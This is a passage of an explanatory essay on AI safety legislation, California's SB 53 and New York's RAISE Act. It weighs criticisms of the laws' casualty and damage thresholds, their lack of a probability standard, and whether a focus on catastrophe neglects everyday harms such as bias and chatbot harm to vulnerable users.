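A critic could reasonably call the casualty thresholds arbitrary. An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California State Assembly, and a later draft lowered it to more than 50. New York's original bill used 100 or more, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported, before legislators adopted California's figure. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, while OpenAI's threshold was many times higher.

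The law also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. If 50 casualties are meant to be as bad as $1 billion in damage, each death or serious injury counts as $20 million.

The exact number has a limited effect because it mainly determines which risks companies must assess and which incidents they must report, not which companies must publish a framework. Even below that number, a developer must report any death or injury that results from losing control of a model. A different number would still leave out harms just below it.

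A bigger weakness is that California's law doesn't specify a probability. The British limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. California's "foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so two developers could comply fully with the law while accepting very different risks. Legislators had some reason to leave the number out, since nobody can yet calculate it reliably for AI.

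### Whether catastrophe crowds out everyday harm

Other critics think catastrophes get too much attention. In 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

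Rules built around single disasters leave out harms that accumulate gradually or across many small incidents. If a model committed 300,000 unrelated thefts of $10,000, losses would total $3 billion, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold. A chatbot that gradually harmed thousands of vulnerable people would not meet California's definition either. Capability thresholds have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues note that they are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

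There is less evidence that attention to catastrophe *causes* neglect of everyday harm. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential threats from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and a regulator with limited staff may still have to choose between working on catastrophic risks and working on everyday harms.

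Legislators have also addressed everyday harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deception, and describes the RAISE Act as an exception. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor signed another law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
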